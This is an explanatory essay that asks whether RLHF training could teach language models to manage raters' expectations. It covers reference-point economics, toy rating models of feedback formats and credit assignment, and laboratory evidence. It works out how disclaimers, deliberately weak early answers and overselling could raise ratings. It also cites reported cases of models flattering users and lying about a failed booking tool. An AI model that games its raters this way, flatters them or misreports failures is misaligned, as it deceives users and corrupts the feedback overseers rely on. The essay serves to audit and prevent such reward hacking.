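# Could AI models learn to manage their raters' expectations?

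## How ratings become reward, and what a reference point is

Developers train AI language models partly on ratings of their answers. A person or a second model (the rater) scores an answer, and training then makes similar answers more or less likely. This improves the model only so far as higher ratings mean better answers. But raters usually have some expectation of what they will get. If that expectation affects the rating, a model can score higher by giving better answers or by changing what raters expect.

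Suppose two programmers take the same bug to two coding assistants. The cautious assistant says the bug "may not be fixable", then returns a working patch after a few minutes. The confident assistant promises a quick fix and returns an identical patch in the same time. The first programmer gives five stars, relieved that the bug could be fixed at all, while the second, who expected a quick fix, gives four. If training uses only the ratings, it will reward the cautious conversation more, making the pessimistic forecast more likely along with the patch.

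The forecast may have been honest. Expectation-setting text describes a model's ability, the difficulty of a task or the likely quality of the work, and users often need it. Expectation management occurs when training has reinforced such text because it raises ratings, not because it informs. It can also occur without words. In a session, which is a series of outputs seen by one rater, weak early work could make the later work look good.

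### From a judgment to a reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used its three steps to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still give those steps as the typical pipeline.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts. The company trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Then, for each of some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine of the model's outputs from best to worst, and OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict which output they would prefer. Finally, the model being trained, called the policy, answered prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the policy to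 make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty kept the policy from drifting too far from the model produced in the first step.

The reward model rests on a simple formula, the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to one prompt, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can determine only the differences between rewards. Adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change how well the formula fits the data.

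The contractors' judgments reach the policy only through this learned score, so the score can pass on any regular quirk in them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) write in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that a preference label "is not a direct measurement of output quality". They let the score depend on the rater's state as well as on the prompt and the answer. They are concerned with raters under strain, for instance from distressing material, but a rater's expectations can be treated as part of that state too. They also note that preference datasets usually hold prompts, answers and labels, and hardly ever what the rater had seen before, which is the first thing an auditor would need to check whether expectations affected the ratings.

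Rankings are one of several kinds of feedback that can be turned into reward. A ranking breaks down into pairwise comparisons, each showing which of two outputs to the same prompt the rater preferred. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 comparisons. An absolute rating scores a single output with a number or a thumbs up or down. Ordinary users mostly give absolute ratings, because they see one answer and press a button. Williams, Carroll and colleagues point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that this feedback costs the provider nothing. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal from users' thumbs to an update of its GPT-4o model. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and the company began withdrawing it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it believed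 the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting such behaviour.

Some developers take the signal from what users do instead of from a rating button. Cursor, which makes a code editor, serves new versions of its Composer model to programmers and turns their responses into reward. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues judge progress by measures such as whether the model's edits stay in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up, and they can ship an improved version every five hours. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the follow-up message itself. If a user complains, for example, that the answer should have been a plain yes or no, the method compares the probability the model gives each word of its earlier answer with and without the complaint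 in its context, and trains on the difference. Such signals are noisy, and in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that the content of users' feedback helped training on short test questions but not on longer and more complex ones.

### The reference point

A reference point is the standard a person compares an outcome with when they feel it as a gain or a loss. The textbook chapter *Reference dependence* lists four candidates: the status quo, what the person has recently been used to, a goal, and recent expectations. These differ for a programmer with a bug. The status quo is broken code, so any working patch is a gain. Her recent experience is the answers the assistant gave earlier that day. Her goal might be to ship by six o'clock. Her expectation is whatever she believed the assistant would manage.

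Goals show most clearly how the same result can feel like success or failure. In an example the chapter takes from Heath and colleagues, Sally aims for 31 sit-ups and Trish for 39. Both stop, exhausted, at 35, which pleases Sally but not Trish.

A model can influence some of these standards more than others. It can't change the state of the code before the conversation began. It can shape recent experience through the quality of its earlier answers, and it can lower a goal by proposing a smaller task. It may need only one sentence to shift an expectation.

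In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2006) also use expectations as the central reference point. They argue that an employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 feels a loss, no matter how much richer the salary makes her. Abeler, Falk and colleagues (2009) tested the idea with a laboratory task in *Reference Points and Effort Provision*. They give a similar example in which two workers get the same 5% raise, and the one who expected 10% is probably less satisfied.

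Kőszegi and Rabin write a person's utility, or satisfaction, as a sum of two parts:

u = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r))

Here c is the outcome the person gets and m(c) is its value taken by itself: how good the patch is to someone with no prior idea of it. The reference point is r, so m(r) is the value of the patch she had in mind. The function μ turns the gap between the two into a feeling of gain or loss. In its simplest version it consists of two straight lines:

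μ(x) = ηx when x is zero or more, and μ(x) = ηλx when x is below zero.

The number η (eta) sets how much gains and losses count relative to the outcome itself. If η were zero, expectations would not matter. The number λ (lambda) represents loss aversion. It is greater than 1, so falling short of the reference point counts more than exceeding it by the same amount.

Put the patch at 6 on a ten-point scale, and take η = 0.5 and λ = 2, values chosen for easy arithmetic.

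| What the assistant said | Expected, m(r) | Delivered, m(c) | Gain or loss, μ | Utility, u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "May not be fixable" | 4 | 6 | +1 | 7 |
| Nothing | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Promised a quick fix | 8 | 6 | −2 | 4 |

The same patch gets a 7 with a warning and a 4 with a confident promise. Most of that gap comes from the broken promise, which lowers the rating by two points, while the warning raises it by only one. To match the cautious assistant's 7 after making its promise, the confident assistant would have to deliver a patch worth 7.5, a quarter better than the one it wrote. Improving quality by a point still raises the rating more than lowering the expectation by a point. An extra point of quality adds 1.5 when the patch beats the expectation and 2 when it falls short, while lowering the expectation by a point adds 0.5 and 1, respectively. Lowering expectations is still tempting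 because a warning takes one line, while a better patch takes skill.

The formula describes satisfaction, which may not determine the rating, since a rater who feels let down may still give the stars she thinks the work deserves. For Kőszegi and Rabin, the reference point is what a person believed in the recent past, so it doesn't change as soon as she gets news. They suggest that someone who learns five minutes ahead that a long-expected $100 won't arrive adjusts her beliefs at once but still feels the loss five minutes later. On that view, a warning printed directly above the finished code may come too late to change the rater's reference point, while one given at the start of a long job has time to work.

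### Contrast and assimilation

In this formula, a higher expectation can only lower the rating of the same output, an effect called contrast. This matches Kőszegi and Rabin's proof that, for a fixed outcome, a lower reference point makes a person happier. *Context-dependent choice and evaluation in real-world consumer behavior* uses contrast to explain patterns in Yelp reviews, treating a rating as the customer's experience minus what the customer expected.

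Assimilation is the reverse effect, in which a higher expectation raises the rating of the same output because the rater's impression moves toward what she expected. *Humans judge faces in incomplete photographs as physically more attractive* reports an experiment with 424 online participants, in which people told to expect faces that others had rated above average gave higher ratings. A meta-analysis in the dissertation *Advancing Theory of Consumer Satisfaction and Word-of-Mouth* also found that consumers' satisfaction ratings move toward their expectations. Similarly, a programmer who trusts her assistant might rate a clumsy function higher than she otherwise would.

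A single rating can reflect both effects. Suppose the programmer's impression of the patch moves some fraction of the way from its true value of 6 toward the value she expected, and she then feels the remaining gap as a gain or loss. With the numbers in the table, the warning earns a higher rating than the promise if that fraction is below three sevenths (about 43%), and a lower one if it is above.

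The two effects therefore reward opposite strategies. Where contrast dominates, a model gains by playing down its ability, calling tasks hard and perhaps opening with weaker work. Where assimilation dominates, it gains by sounding confident. An intermediate strategy may also work. *Hedonic contrast under misleading labels*, a study of food labelling, reviews models of expectation in which small or unnoticed mismatches produce assimilation and large, obvious ones produce contrast. This is compatible with Anderson's (1973) finding in *Consumer Dissatisfaction* that too wide a gap between high expectations and a product's performance can lead to a worse evaluation than a somewhat narrower gap. Under such a rule, the best strategy would be to promise slightly more than the model delivers, which is harder for an auditor to spot than either understatement or bragging.

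### The hypothesis in four links

The claim that training could produce expectation management is a chain:

1. Ratings depend on what raters expect.
2. The model's outputs move those expectations.
3. Credit assignment, the part of training that decides which earlier outputs a later reward reinforces, reaches the outputs that moved them.
4. Training finds the strategy and reinforces it.

A break anywhere is enough to stop it.

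Expectations may have no meaningful effect on ratings. When a rater runs the code against a set of tests and reports the result, relief or disappointment can do little to change the rating. And where contrast and assimilation are about equally strong, they cancel out.

Expectations may depend on things other than the model's outputs, such as the product's reputation, its price or last week's experience with it. An expert may see for herself how hard a bug is to fix. And someone who has heard "may not be fixable" before forty successful fixes has good reason to ignore it. Still, it would be odd if nothing an assistant said affected what its users believed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this influence mathematically. In its model, a person's "cognitive state", which includes beliefs, emotions and preferences, determines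 how she evaluates what the AI does, and the AI's actions can change that state.

Credit assignment depends on how the developer sets up training. Ouyang and colleagues gave the policy one prompt, took one response, rewarded it and ended the episode. Under that setup, a forecast in the same response as the patch shares the patch's reward, but a forecast two turns earlier gets none of it. More generally, Carroll and colleagues observe that a system in training cannot carry out any influence that takes more steps than the training horizon covers. Even a one-step horizon is not complete protection. In their example, clickbait earns reward at the first click and loses the user's trust later, so a longer horizon removes the incentive. An overconfident promise could follow the same pattern.

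Training also has to find such a strategy. People find them through practice. Kőszegi and Rabin mention car dealers who promise a very low price and try to raise it once the buyer has got used to the idea of owning the car, and these dealers presumably learn how far they can go. A policy has to produce the behaviour by chance while it samples answers, and the gain in reward has to stand out from the noise and outweigh the penalty for drift. Training has produced comparable behaviour. At one point Cursor's Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward function did not penalise code it had not written. Williams and colleagues trained a booking assistant on simulated feedback in conversations where the booking tool failed. It learned to lie about the failure, and sometimes to ask whether the user really wanted to make the trip, which comes close to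 lowering the goal after missing it. However, neither team measured what users expected, and a language model played the users in the booking experiment.

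## Check which feedback formats reward a shift in expectations

An auditor can learn a good deal from the design of a feedback process before measuring any effect. Some designs cancel out what the rater expected, while others give the policy more reward for changing it. Three questions tell them apart:

1. Is the rating absolute or pairwise?
2. Do the compared outputs share one expectation?
3. Does later reward reach earlier turns?

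The answers lie in the rating interface, the instructions to raters and the training code, so the check needs no new data.

### A toy rating

A made-up rating rule, simple enough to work by hand, shows what follows from each answer:

R = q + v(q − r), where v(x) = x for gains and v(x) = 2x for losses.

In this formula, q is the quality of the output, r is the quality the rater expected, and R is the rating she gives. It is Kőszegi and Rabin's formula with η set to 1 and λ to 2, plus the assumption that the rater reports exactly how satisfied she feels. *Setting Quality Expectations When Entering a Market* (Kopalle and Lehmann, 2006) models customer satisfaction using the same two parts, quality and the gap between quality and expectation, to work out how much a firm should promise.

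The rule is only an illustration. Its numbers aren't fitted to real ratings, and expectations may affect ratings much less than it assumes, or in the opposite direction. But whether expectations affect the reward depends mostly on how the feedback format works, and small round numbers are enough to show that.

### Is the rating absolute or pairwise?

Suppose a rater has the same expectation of two patches for the same bug, one of quality 6 and one of quality 5.

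| | She expects 7 | She expects 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch of quality 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Patch of quality 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Margin | 3 | 2 |

The rater's expectations move the absolute ratings by four and five points. The worse patch gets a 6 from a rater who expects little, and the better patch gets a 4 from a rater who expects a lot. Training on raw scores would therefore reward low expectations more than the extra point of quality. But the order within each column stays the same, so a rater who only has to pick the better patch picks the same one whatever she expected.

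In the toy model, each point of quality adds three rating points below the rater's expectation and two above it. Both patches fall short of the demanding rater's expectation but exceed a low one, so lowering expectations shrinks the margin between them from 3 to 2. If the ratings are read as scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, the better patch wins 95% of the time with a margin of 3 and 88% with a margin of 2. Low expectations therefore make the comparison noisier, but the better patch is still more likely to win.

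AI judges can behave in a similar way. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) found that telling a judge how readers or an earlier judge had responded to a text shifted its scores in every configuration, in one case by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. The paper also reports that absolute scores shifted while the ranking of the texts mostly held, though how well it held varied by configuration.

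Whether a feedback format rewards a shift in expectations depends on the training code as well as the rating button, because the code may turn absolute scores into comparisons. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, does this. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the policy writes several answers to one prompt and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The difference, called the advantage, determines whether training makes the answer more or less likely. If the two patches form a group, the subtraction removes the large shift in level between the raters. The demanding rater's scores of 4 and 1 become +1.5 and −1.5, and the undemanding rater's 8 and 6 become +1 and −1.

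An ordinary user who gives a thumbs up has seen only one answer, so there is no group of answers to compare it with. A developer who trains directly on her rating trains on her expectations as well as her judgment. If the developer first trains a reward model on many users' ratings, that model can score a whole group of answers to the same conversation. Expectations set by the conversation then cancel out, but expectations set by the answers themselves do not.

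### Do the compared outputs share one expectation?

Now suppose the policy writes a preface for each patch. A modest preface for the patch of quality 5 sets the rater's expectation at 4, and the patch gets a 6. A confident preface for the patch of quality 6 sets the expectation at 7, and that patch gets a 4. The worse patch scores two points higher, so it would win 88% of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry formula and get an advantage of +1 in a GRPO group.

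Pairwise comparison therefore removes only the expectations that both outputs share, such as those set by the prompt, the earlier conversation or the product's reputation. It doesn't protect against expectations set by text inside an answer. The toy model probably overstates this danger because it assumes that each preface changes the rater's expectations immediately, and only for its own patch. A rater who sees both answers may apply the expectation set by one preface to the other patch, and on Kőszegi and Rabin's account, an expectation formed seconds earlier may not yet serve as her reference point.

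Comparison can even magnify the effect of wording. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took answers that an AI judge had rejected and rewrote them to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Across four open models acting as judges, the rewriting reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of those based on absolute scores. In a second test, the judges compared answers that followed the instructions equally well and differed only in style. They gave both answers the same absolute score at least about 85% of the time, but declared a tie in at most about 7% of pairwise comparisons. When the answers were otherwise similar, the judges seem to have chosen by tone. The experiment used neither human raters nor forecasts about the work, so it doesn't measure expectation management, but it is evidence against assuming that switching to pairwise comparison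 is always safer.

Training can make a phrase much more common even if its wording has only a small advantage. When Baldo and colleagues trained a counselling model with a reward model built on clinical psychologists' preferences, the share of its replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. A preface such as "this may be hard to fix" also comes at the start of a reply and could spread in the same way.

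In the toy model, the firmness of a forecast also affects the rating. Kőszegi and Rabin let the reference point be a set of possibilities, and the person compares the outcome with each of them. A rater who thinks 4 and 8 equally likely, and gets a 6, feels a gain of two against the 4 and a loss of two, counted double, against the 8. These average to a loss of one, so she gives a 5. Had she firmly expected a 6, she would have given a 6. In the toy model, then, low and definite forecasts do better than forecasts that honestly admit a wide range. Kőszegi and Rabin say they know of no evidence on whether disappointment outweighs relief in such mixed cases.

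#### Pairs that only look shared

Some datasets contain pairs that no rater compared directly. The developer collects absolute ratings, takes two answers to the same prompt and records the one with the higher score as preferred. If different people gave the scores, or one person gave them a week apart, the scores reflect different expectations. The pair then has the same weakness as an absolute rating, because the result depends on what each rater expected at the time. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) offers a simple check, which is to collect direct rankings of the same responses and count how often they agree with the order that the ratings imply. Disagreement can have other causes, but if there is little of it, differing expectations are probably a smaller problem.

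When scores are converted into comparison pairs, the two scores in a pair can reflect the same expectation if they were given close enough together. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, used recordings of 50 people who continuously scored software agents learning three simple games, for five or ten minutes a game. They hypothesised that people first reward an agent for trying things and later expect it to head for the goal, so the same behaviour earns a good score early and a bad one late. Similar behaviour did get very different scores from the same person, which could reflect a drifting standard but also inattention. The researchers therefore compared only scores given within a window of ten consecutive clips, about five seconds, and treated small differences as ties. When people's feedback was good to begin with, agents trained on these pairs did better than agents trained on the raw scores.

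Comparisons of whole conversations have the opposite problem. A rater reads both conversations in one sitting, but they share only their opening, and the rater forms different expectations from each one after that. By the last turn, the rater may judge one final patch against an earlier promise and the other against an earlier warning.

### Does later reward reach earlier turns?

Over several turns, the rater's expectation changes with the answers she sees. In this example, it starts at 5 and moves halfway to the quality of each answer. In *The Effects of Advertised and Observed Quality*, Kopalle and Lehmann found in two computer-controlled shopping experiments that this kind of partial adjustment describes how shoppers update their expectations of a new product.

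The toy model can compare three strategies. One delivers quality 6 on all three turns. Another holds back on the first turn and delivers 5, 6 and 6. The third also delivers 6 on every turn but opens with a disclaimer that lowers the rater's starting expectation to 4.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady quality | 7 | 6.5 | 6.25 | 19.75 |
| Weak first turn | 5 | 7 | 6.5 | 18.5 |
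| Steady quality with a disclaimer | 8 | 7 | 6.5 | 21.5 |

The weak first turn and the disclaimer both leave the rater expecting a 5 at the start of the second turn, and her ratings are identical from then on. But her first-turn rating is two points lower with the weak turn and one point higher with the disclaimer.

A longer session wouldn't make up for the weak start. It gains half a point on the second turn, a quarter on the third, an eighth on the fourth and so on, but these gains never total more than one point, and it lost two. Popescu and Wu (2007) reached a related conclusion about pricing in *Dynamic Pricing Strategies with Reference Effects*. They studied a seller whose customers compare each price with a reference price that adapts to past prices, and proved that the seller's best prices settle at a constant level if customers are loss averse. Otherwise, the best policy is to cycle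 prices. Loss aversion seems to offer modest protection here against deliberate ups and downs.

The weak start does score higher overall if the first turn counts for little. In the three-turn example, the first turn's weight has to be less than three eighths of the weight of each later turn, so that the last two turns carry more than about 84% of the total. If only the last turn counts, the weak start wins by 6.5 to 6.25, and two worthless answers followed by a patch of quality 6 would score 10.75. That last result is unrealistic, because real users would have left by then. The market-entry model of Kopalle and Lehmann includes a similar effect, since customers who expect little don't buy in the first place. In that model, understating quality is most attractive when later sales bring in most of the profit. Paid annotators, unlike users and customers, can't leave, because they have to rate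 whatever comes up.

Late turns may largely determine a rating even when nobody designed the process that way. Das Gupta, Karmarkar and Roels (2016), in *The Design of Experiential Services with Acclimation and Memory Decay*, modelled customers who get used to a level of service and whose memory of it fades. In their model, short experiences were most satisfying when the level of service rose throughout. A user who gives one rating at the end of a conversation may adapt and forget in the same way, whatever the instructions on the rating form.

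#### How training shares out the reward

The effect of the rater's scores depends on which turns the training code uses them to reinforce. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) distinguishes three arrangements: a reward for the final outcome only, a single delayed reward that adds up all the turns, and a separate reward for each turn. With the toy's numbers, rewarding only the last answer favours the weak start, adding up the turns favours steady quality, and all three arrangements favour the disclaimer.

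Separate rewards for each turn leave a further choice. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, trained models on conversations with simulated users and tried several ways of passing rewards back:

- Each turn can keep only its own reward, so that a disclaimer profits only in the same turn as the patch.
- Every turn can receive the same reward, so that early talk shares in whatever the conversation earns.
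- Each turn can receive its own reward plus later rewards, multiplied by a discount factor γ for every turn of delay. This is called reward-to-go.

Under reward-to-go, the first turn of the steady strategy gets 7 + 6.5γ + 6.25γ², the weak first turn gets 5 + 7γ + 6.5γ², and the disclaimer gets 8 + 7γ + 6.5γ². For every γ from 0 to 1, the weak turn gets less than the steady one and the disclaimer gets more. Giving each turn only its own reward would limit expectation management most, but Qian and colleagues found that this often made the rewards too sparse and quickly led training to collapse.

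Later reward often reaches early turns. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that many methods for training agents use one reward for the whole run. Zhang (2026) explains in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, that basic GRPO then gives every token the same advantage, in runs that can last a hundred turns, so a remark in the first turn gets as much reinforcement as the patch in the last. Much of this training rewards success at a task that a program can check, which leaves no rater to influence. Managing a rater's expectations becomes possible when a developer replaces that check with a person's or a model's rating.

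Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, designed a method that credits early moves for their later effects. It compares entire conversations, because a move that looks bad by itself can belong to a good plan. In their example, a seller asks too high a price at first, which may later raise the price of the sale. Comparing whole conversations is a reasonable way to reward clarifying questions, which look worse than answers until the rater sees what came of them. But the seller's opening price also works by managing expectations, and the same method can teach a model to give early warnings because they improve the rater's later judgment of its work.

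More refined credit assignment may not separate the two. Zhang proves that when something outside the recorded text affects the outcome, it may be impossible to tell from the text, actions and rewards even whether an action helped or hurt. A rater's expectation is one such unrecorded factor. An auditor has to run the conversation from the same point with and without a disclaimer to measure its effect on the reward.

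A developer can also reward early turns without any credit assignment. If they test two versions of a model on different users and keep the one with the higher average rating, they select for everything that version did, including the expectations it set earlier. This selection doesn't appear in the training code, so the audit should also cover how the developer chooses between versions.

Deliberate early weakness, then, increases total reward only when late turns carry most of the reward and some of it is credited to the weak turn. Telling raters what to expect can help in every format that rewards the text containing the statement, because it sacrifices no reward. Even a disclaimer that lowered the expectation by a tenth of a point would gain a little. It is less clear how much such statements change real expectations. In the shopping experiments, observed quality changed people's expectations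 more than advertised quality did, and people accepted bad news more readily than good, which would favour a warning over a boast.

### The same formats under assimilation

So far a higher expectation has lowered the rating. Under assimilation it raises it, and a second toy rule can stand for this:

R = q + 0.3(r − q)

The rater's judgment now moves 30% of the way from the true quality towards what she expected. Suppose the prefaces on the two patches are swapped. The patch of quality 5 is introduced with confidence, so she expects a 7 and gives it 5.6. The patch of quality 6 is introduced modestly, so she expects a 4 and gives it 5.4. The worse patch wins again, this time because the policy oversold it. Weak early work doesn't help the policy under this rule, since it gets a lower rating itself and also lowers the ratings that follow.

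A shared expectation is still harmless. The rater scores the patches 6.3 and 5.6 if she expects 7 of both, and 5.4 and 4.7 if she expects 4, so the margin is 0.7 either way. An auditor can therefore classify a format without knowing whether contrast or assimilation dominates. The auditor needs to know which one dominates only to decide whether to search the model's answers for excessive modesty or excessive confidence.

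### The "reference point" in KTO

The training method KTO (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also uses the term "reference point", but for something else. Its training objective is based on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's idea of gains and losses around a reference point. KTO learns from outputs labelled desirable or undesirable. For each output, it computes how much more likely the policy is to produce it than the model was before this training, on a logarithmic scale, and subtracts a reference point, z₀.

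This z₀ is calculated from the model. In theory it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy and the earlier model, which measures how far the policy has drifted overall. In practice the code estimates it for each small batch of examples by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts. Ethayarajh and colleagues say developers can set z₀ to zero when the earlier model has already trained on the desirable examples, which would make no sense if z₀ recorded what a rater had hoped for. They note that a person's own reference point would give too much weight to outputs she had recently judged, but their method doesn't measure that reference point.

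Using KTO therefore doesn't correct for raters' expectations. How much those expectations can affect training depends on where the labels came from. If a modest preface led a rater to give a thumbs up, the whole output, including the preface, is treated as desirable in training. If the labels were derived from pairwise comparisons, as in many of the KTO experiments, they retain any effect that expectations had on those comparisons.

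### Common formats and their exposure

In the table, "talk" means text that sets expectations by playing the work down or up. The last column assumes that expectations affect the rater. A weak start can increase the reward only if the rater judges later work by contrast with it.

| Feedback format | Absolute or pairwise? | Shared expectation? | Does later reward reach earlier turns? | What can raise the reward |
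|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program checks the result | Neither | No rater | Varies | Neither talk nor a weak start |
| Thumbs or stars for one answer, used directly | Absolute | No | No | Talk inside the answer |
| Scores for several answers to one prompt, minus their average | Absolute, made relative | Yes, except for text inside the answers | No | Talk inside the answer |
| Choice between two answers to the same conversation so far | Pairwise | Yes, except for text inside the answers | No | Talk inside the answer |
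| Pairs built from separate absolute ratings | Pairwise in form only | Only if one rater gave both close together | Usually not | Talk inside the answer; inherited expectations also distort the pairs |
| A rating for each turn, which keeps its own reward | Absolute | No | No | Talk in the same turn as the work |
| A rating for each turn, added up or passed back | Absolute | No | Yes | Talk in any earlier turn; a weak start only if late turns dominate |
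| One rating at the end, credited to every turn | Absolute | No | Yes | Talk in any turn; a weak start if the rating mostly reflects the ending |
| Choice between two whole conversations | Pairwise | Only at the opening | Yes | Talk in any turn; a weak start if the choice mostly reflects the ending |

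## Judge the evidence that expectations act as reference points

The toy ratings depend on the assumption that people feel an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to what they expected. Economists have tested this idea in the laboratory, with mixed results. They give participants different expectations about a payment or a gift, then observe how long the participants work or whether they trade. These experiments measure choices rather than ratings, so they are only indirect evidence about raters, but they are the most direct tests of Kőszegi and Rabin's theory.

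### Working for a payment that may not come

Abeler and colleagues paid students in Bonn to count the zeros in tables of zeros and ones, a task dull and pointless enough that people would do it only for the money. Each student worked alone and could stop whenever she liked, up to an hour. Before starting, she chose one of two sealed envelopes, which she opened only after she stopped. One held a card granting her 20 cents for each table she had counted, and the other a card granting her a fixed payment. The fixed payment was €3 for 60 students and €7 for another 60.

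Someone who cares only about money and effort should ignore the fixed payment, because counting another table doesn't change it. On Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, however, she half expects to receive it, so it becomes part of her reference point. While her earnings are below the fixed payment, drawing the earnings card would feel like a loss, and every further table makes that loss smaller. Once her earnings are above it, every further table adds to what she would lose by drawing the other card. If w is the piece rate, a table is worth

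w/2 + (w/4)η(λ − 1) below the fixed payment, and w/2 − (w/4)η(λ − 1) above it.

With the toy rating's values, η = 1 and λ = 2, that is 15 cents below the fixed payment and 5 cents above it. People should therefore tend to stop exactly at the fixed payment, and should work longer when it is higher.

Students stopped at €9.22 on average when the fixed payment was €7, compared with €7.37 when it was €3, and the €7 group worked about six minutes longer. Students were also more likely to stop at exactly the fixed payment their own group had been offered. About 15% of the €3 group stopped at exactly €3, compared with 2% of the €7 group, and 17% of the €7 group stopped at exactly €7, compared with 3% of the €3 group. Another 60 students saw €3 just as often, but as a possible bonus on top of guaranteed earnings, so they couldn't reduce the possible loss by working. Only 3% of them stopped at €3,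 which suggests that the €3 group didn't stop there just because they had seen the number.

*Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?* (Heffetz, 2018) gives another explanation, from the economists Keith Ericson and Andreas Fuster. The students didn't know that chance had decided the size of their fixed payment. They may have read the amount as a hint about how much work the experimenter expected, which would also make them work longer when it was €7.

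In *The Limits of Expectations-Based Reference Dependence* (2017), Gneezy, Goette and colleagues extended the design to nine versions. In those with a single fixed payment, people worked less when it was $3 than when it was $7, as in Bonn, but they worked about as much when it was $0 or $14 as when it was $7. Three other versions largely removed the hint. In all three, people might receive $0 or $14 instead of their earnings, and only the odds differed. Effort should have risen with the overall chance of getting $14, but people stopped at an average of $7.35 when that chance was one eighth, $4.86 when it was two eighths and $8.34 when it was three eighths. Each group had only about 30 people, so random variation may explain part of the dip, but Heffetz knows of no model that predicts it.

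### Trading a mug for a pen

People who have just received an object often prefer to keep it rather than trade it for another of similar value. Economists call this the endowment effect. If expectations serve as reference points, people may keep the object because they expected to go home with it, and the effect should weaken when they expect to be able to trade.

Ericson and Fuster (2011) gave 45 people a mug each and flipped a coin in front of them to set their chance of being allowed to swap it for a pen at either 10% or 90%. Of those with a 10% chance, 77% chose to keep the mug, compared with 43% of those with a 90% chance. But an earlier version with 63 people, who didn't see a coin flip, had the opposite result, with 38% of those with a low chance choosing to keep the mug and 71% of those with a high chance. People in the earlier version may have taken a low chance of trading as a sign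 that the mug was worth less than the pen.

Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, tested the effect of expectations without ownership. A coin toss assigned each of 102 people a mug or a pen as their default gift. Some had a 99% chance of having to take the default, and the others had a 99% chance of a free choice. People assigned the mug were more likely to choose it than people assigned the pen, by 8 percentage points when the default was nearly certain and by 17 points when a free choice was nearly certain. Kőszegi and Rabin's theory predicts that the toss should affect choices mainly when the default is nearly certain. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the result, since 94 of the 102 answered a quiz on the odds correctly at the first attempt. A larger experiment with 434 people also found no strong evidence that expectations mattered.

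Heffetz and List later gave people the object outright, as Ericson and Fuster had, and still found no sign of the predicted effect. Their samples were large enough to rule out a difference as big as Ericson and Fuster's 34 points, but they could have missed a smaller one.

### The 2016 replications

Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, repeated 18 experiments from two leading journals. They used samples large enough to have at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. Eleven experiments replicated, and the average effect was 66% of the original size.

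The replications of the studies by Abeler and colleagues and by Ericson and Fuster were among the seven that didn't meet the usual standard of p < 0.05. Heffetz reports that the counting task, repeated with 318 people, produced an effect 36% as large as the original (p = 0.160). The Ericson and Fuster replication, with 262 people, produced an effect 69% as large (p = 0.055). It repeated an experiment that asked 112 people how much money they would accept for an object they had received, rather than the mug-for-pen trade.

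FORRT's *Expectations as Endowments*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the Ericson and Fuster replication as "failed". That is correct under the p < 0.05 rule, but the effect was two thirds the original size and only just missed the threshold, so it is still weak evidence for the theory. The result for the counting task is more damaging because, if the replication is right, the original experiment overstated the effect nearly threefold.

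### Do averages hide opposite reactions?

Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026) argue in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* that the earlier tests wrongly assumed that everyone is loss averse. Some people are gain-seeking, meaning that a gain pleases them more than an equal loss hurts, so their λ is below 1. In these experiments, they should react in the opposite direction from loss-averse people, so the average effect across both groups could be near zero even if everyone's reference point depends on expectations.

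To test this, the researchers first measured each person's attitude to gains and losses, then changed their expectations. In the first experiment, 500 people said how many lines of blurry Greek text they would transcribe at different piece rates. Some rates were fixed, and others were uncertain but had the same average. A loss-averse person offers less work when the rate is uncertain. Among the 453 people with usable answers, the researchers estimated that 71% were loss averse and 29% were gain-seeking, but for half of them the estimate was too imprecise to rule out either.

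The same people then had a 50% chance of earning a piece rate and a 50% chance of receiving a payment unrelated to their work. That payment was usually $20 in one condition and usually $0 in the other. People offered about 26% more work when $20 was likely. The increase tended to be larger for more loss-averse people, though the correlation was only 0.18. Gain-seeking people should have offered less work, but on average they offered slightly more.

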